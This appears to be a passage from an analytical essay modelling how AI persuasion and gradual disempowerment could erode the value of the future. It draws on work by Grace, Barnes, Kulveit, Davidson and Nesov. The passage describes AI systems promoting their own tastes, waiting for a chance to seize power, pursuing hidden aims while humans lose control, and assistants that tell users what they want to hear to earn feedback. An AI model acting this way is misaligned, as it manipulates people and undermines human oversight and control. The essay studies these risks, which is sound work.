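A high m means that people are malleable, and a low r means that value is fragile. If people would otherwise have used everything perfectly, high malleability alone removes less than a tenth of the value, high fragility alone removes about a fifth, and the two together remove 94%.

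The loss is much smaller if h is 0.1, the top of MacAskill's range for the future. Influence improves the outcome in the first two rows, though that would take an influencer with far better values than the public, or a lot of luck.

The variable m measures resources rather than people, so it is high if a company influences only a tenth of the population but that tenth owns most of the wealth. The values of h and r must be judged by the same standard.

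### Why a few holdouts can matter so much

On a bounded view, we can apply the same curve as before, 1 − exp(−500x), to the total, (1 − m)h + mr. If 5% of resources stay with uninfluenced people who use them perfectly, the future keeps nearly all its value, even if the other 95% produces nothing. If everyone's values change, the score is 0.993 when r is 0.01 but 0.39 when r is 0.001. A large loss on this curve therefore requires influence that reaches almost everybody and makes their values much worse.

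People's average malleability can matter less than how much they differ in it. Suppose each tenth of the way from a person's old values to the influencer's halves the value they get from resources, so a complete change divides it by about a thousand. Compare two societies with the same average change. In one, everyone moves 95% of the way. In the other, 95% of people change completely and 5% don't change at all. On the linear view, the uniform society scores 0.0014 and the uneven one scores 0.051, about 37 times as much. On the bounded curve, the uniform society scores 0.50 and the uneven one scores almost exactly 1.

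Whether it is worse for everyone to change partly or for some people to change completely depends on how value falls as people's goals move. Suppose moving less than halfway did no harm and moving further ruined everything. A society where everyone moved 40% of the way would then lose nothing, while one where 40% of people changed completely would lose 40% of its value on the linear view. Nobody knows how value actually falls, but this pattern fits the claim that value is fragile.

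The model leaves out trade, which could give holdouts more than their original share, and threats, which could take that share away. The linear formula can represent outcomes worse than nothing with a negative r. The bounded curve lets a small amount of good elsewhere make up for such outcomes, but some bounded views don't allow this. The model also assumes the split is final, so it leaves out any later recovery.

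### Tastes that spread without a takeover

In Katja Grace's scenario, an AI system promotes its odd tastes without conquering anyone. Here m would be close to 1, because people everywhere would use its logo and slang. But r would also stay close to 1 if the system's tastes required only a few red stripes.

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Grace argues that such a system has little reason to prefer total control. Holding 1% of the world might give it about 1% of the future in expectation. It might lose that share in later struggles or end up with everything.

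On a linear view, a certain loss of 1% of resources is as bad for humans as a 1% chance of losing them all. On the bounded curve, the certain loss reduces value by almost nothing, while the gamble reduces expected value by 0.01. Someone with a bounded view should therefore greatly prefer an AI system that openly promotes its tastes to one that waits for a chance to seize power.

Grace adds that AI systems that promote their values are easier to notice than those that hide them. But she expects powerful attempts to change human values to come before any AI system can take over. At worst, people might lose everything of value while still formally in charge. She offers this as "just a thought" and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

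### Groups that stop listening to each other

Beth Barnes's worst scenarios begin with competition between ideologies. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she observes that ideologies already gain followers partly by encouraging believers to convert others and keep their children in the faith. Their spread has been limited so far because children copy their parents' beliefs imperfectly and false ideas are at some disadvantage. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits, so the ideologies that spread most aggressively would win more reliably.

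Parents might then protect their children from rival systems by letting them hear only approved ones. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about 25% of people in Britain and about 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married someone from the opposing party.

She describes pessimistic, central and optimistic paths, each at five and ten years from 2021:

- On the pessimistic path, about 30% of young single people talk regularly with an AI companion by 2026, and marketers pay for it to promote their brands. By 2031, some states use AI tutors that researchers have tuned to instil an ideology. Frightened of disinformation, people welcome tools that fix their own beliefs in place, and ideological groups become almost completely isolated.
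- On the central path, assistants learn to give people good arguments for what they already think, because this earns the best feedback. About 1% of people give money to an AI-assisted cult or chat regularly with its AI. Authoritarian states control their populations much better, and democracies become more polarized.
- On the optimistic path, independent groups set standards for truthful AI, and most people filter what they see through systems that meet them. Propaganda is so clumsy that people repeat it in public without believing it.

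Isolation looks less bad than uniformity on a bounded view. Suppose each ideology has a 1% chance of using resources perfectly and otherwise produces nothing. If the whole world follows one ideology, the expected score is about 0.01. If 100 independent groups each control 1% of resources, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the right values, and the expected score on the bounded curve is about 0.63. On the linear view, the expected score is about 0.01 in both worlds.

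That calculation is too favourable to the isolated groups. An ideology that survives by spreading aggressively isn't a random draw from the possible ideologies, and its neighbours may not survive alongside it. The groups would also find it hard to bargain with one another. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) recommends moral tolerance, democracy and stronger shared institutions to make compromise easier, and isolation would undermine all three.

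One reader thought Barnes had concentrated too much on exotic technology. He proposed a simpler scenario, without charming companions, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. Ideologies with access to the best tools gain ground on those without, and they become more dogmatic. His figures are hypothetical, but m is probably more likely to rise this way because the scenario depends on much less capable technology. Barnes guessed that persuasion was about a tenth as large a threat as the standard ways AI might escape human control.

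### Culture that drifts away from people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose control without any group or AI system setting out to take it. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent citizens whose labour it no longer needs. AI also gives the state unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions.

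David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, explained the cultural part in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In the past, groups with very harmful customs tended to die out or be absorbed by others. His extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. Wealth and a single global culture have weakened that check, which is why the economist Robin Hanson worries about cultures drifting at random. AI would add machines that make culture and pass it to one another, and people would spend much of their time talking with machines.

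*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that disempowerment begins in culture. People's values guide politics, and politics regulates the economy. Distorted values would therefore lead to bad politics and weak regulation, and then to faster adoption of AI, which would distort values further. The paper claims that recommendation algorithms have already started this process by radicalising politics and shifting elections, but experiments on feeds have produced much more mixed results.

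The drift might also be hard to see. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites experiments by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew as people repeatedly interacted with AI, and the people did not recognise the AI's influence. The paper infers that whole populations could slowly change their cultural outlook in the same way. That is possible, but the experiments measured perceptual, emotional and social judgements, and a society's values may be harder to change.

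Tom Davidson makes the best-argued criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human labour has kept culture within limits, because cultures that made people unproductive lost out to others, and that this limit would disappear. But he expects people to keep owning most of the wealth. Even if AI systems produced nearly all culture, people would still choose what to consume. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and later generations would copy those who were thriving. In the model's terms, m would stay low because the most easily influenced people would end up controlling few resources.

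Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever dominates the production of culture also shapes the demand that is supposed to keep it in check. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in America and even Elon Musk's views, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people running them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make culture, and that ideas that were bad for Musk had probably reduced his influence.

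Kulveit is right that culture affects consumer demand. But Davidson's check could still work if the harm shows up as lost money, poor health or low status. It would not work on a change like the one in the fishing town, which leaves nobody visibly worse off.

Another reader compared AI-made culture to the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostility to aristocratic power because no flatterer was as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of the content, that content might be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the message they preferred. This would help people who still wanted to keep control, but not those who had already lost interest in it.

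Davidson also tried to write the strongest version of the scenario. In his version, firms and countries compete by using AI systems that also pursue aims of their own. People come to think this is fine, or even that AI should inherit the future, because those beliefs justify what they are already doing. They stop wanting AI systems that challenge these beliefs, and developers stop offering them. Eventually more than 99% of what AI systems produce goes towards things of no value to people, and the few who object control less than 1% of global wealth.

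With m at 0.99 and r at 0.01, the loss on the linear view is 0.98. On the bounded curve, the objectors' 1% preserves nearly all the value. But Davidson adds that a vote might decide how people use the stars, and the objectors would lose it. Then m would equal 1 for everything beyond the solar system, and the outcome on the bounded curve would depend on how low r was. A minority that keeps its values may therefore protect nothing unless it also keeps the right to act on them.

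He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still not very likely. He guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He thought a handful of leaders should be able to get honest advice and make a deal. Kulveit doubted that leaders control their institutions that firmly. For example, the British tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it is spent. If Kulveit is right, m should depend on whose values direct the use of resources rather than on who formally owns them.

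Duvenaud agreed that good advice from AI is the main reason for hope. But people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War, and governments may keep the most capable systems for themselves and allow citizens only restricted ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war or an economic collapse might halt the drift, though either would be bad in itself.

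### Living well on very little

People might also keep their values but lose nearly all the resources. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that this is a likely result of building AI soon on the present course. He expects advanced AI systems to care about humanity at least slightly, perhaps because they learned from human writing. Most people wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources, and he thinks AI systems might treat people similarly. The systems would also have no reason to treat people as farmers treat livestock, because they would have no use for human labour.

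Life on the small share that people kept could be excellent. Their main loss would be room to grow. No one could become a mind as large as the most powerful AI systems, and in the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, people would run out of it early.

Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, a fifth of Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure. If people kept one galaxy and the AI systems produced nothing of value elsewhere, the future would score 0.00000000025 on the linear view and about 0.0000001 on the bounded curve. So even on a bounded view where 1% of resources is plenty, this outcome can be an almost total loss, though everyone alive in it may be delighted.

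Some readers doubted that people would get even that much. One noted that by leaving the Earth its sunlight, an AI civilisation around the Sun would give up about as large a share of its wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, and billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. Nesov replied that there is a good deal of philanthropy, and that humanity as a whole is a more noticeable cause than any one person. Another reader thought the balance very delicate, because people would die out if AI systems valued them slightly less and would share real power if AI systems valued them slightly more. The participants disagreed about how much AI systems would care, and none had direct evidence.

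The colonisation of New Zealand, Sam Clarke's historical precedent, resembles this scenario more than an influenced future. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. They generally welcomed trade with the British, and metal tools and guns made them better off at first. As Clarke tells it, each tribe had good reason to buy guns, since tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the tribes paid partly in land, which allowed more settlers to come. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the settlers were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future.

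The Māori need not have changed what they valued for this account to hold. Each tribe could act sensibly, given its own values, and still contribute to a result that harmed all of them. The precedent is therefore good evidence that people can gradually lose control through trades they welcome, but weak evidence about malleability. It also suggests that stubborn values are not enough protection. If the 5% of holdouts in the model had to sell their resources to defend themselves from their neighbours, they would soon have little left to use in line with their good values.

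### When changing minds helps

Malleability can also be good, because some of the best changes in history came from outside pressure. Forethought gives several examples. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and would have kept it if nobody could have swayed them. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a war. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

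Such changes aren't guaranteed to continue. Forethought suggests that values might have become more authoritarian if the other side had won the Second World War or the Cold War. Much past progress came from mistreated groups that protested on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain. Malleable people would treat chickens or such minds better only if someone else took up their cause.

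Malleability also lets people undo bad changes, but whether this helps depends on when values are locked in. For example, a society might have a 5% chance each generation of making its current values permanent, whether good or bad. Until then, good values are as likely to turn bad as bad values are to turn good.

| Starting values | Chance of ending with good values if 1% of generations switch | The same if 20% of generations switch |
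|---|---|---|
| Good | 86% | 53% |
| Bad | 14% | 47% |

A society does better with malleable people than with stubborn ones if its values are bad, and worse if its values are already good. But both kinds of society may be equally confident that their values are good.

The calculation assumes that pressure is equally likely to improve values or worsen them. If instead good values turn bad in 20% of generations and bad ones recover in 5%, then without lock-in a society has bad values 80% of the time in the long run. Doubling both rates doesn't change this figure. So the long-run outcome depends less on malleability than on whether pressure is more likely to improve values or worsen them.

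The reader who brought up Voltaire was hopeful about this because he thought Voltaire had succeeded partly by being right. But in the experiments with chatbots, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Years of argument and experience may favour the truth more than a fifteen-minute conversation does, but a single system that supplies most of the arguments could remove that advantage.

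Barnes thinks there is probably a point of no return. Once very persuasive systems are common, the people who control them could take over any attempt to check whether AI is telling the truth. If most people already relied on truthful systems to filter what they saw, those filters could protect them when the persuasive systems arrived. But she warns that even a careful effort to make AI truthful could lock in the biases of the people who build it, so people would still need a way to discover that a filter they trust is wrong.
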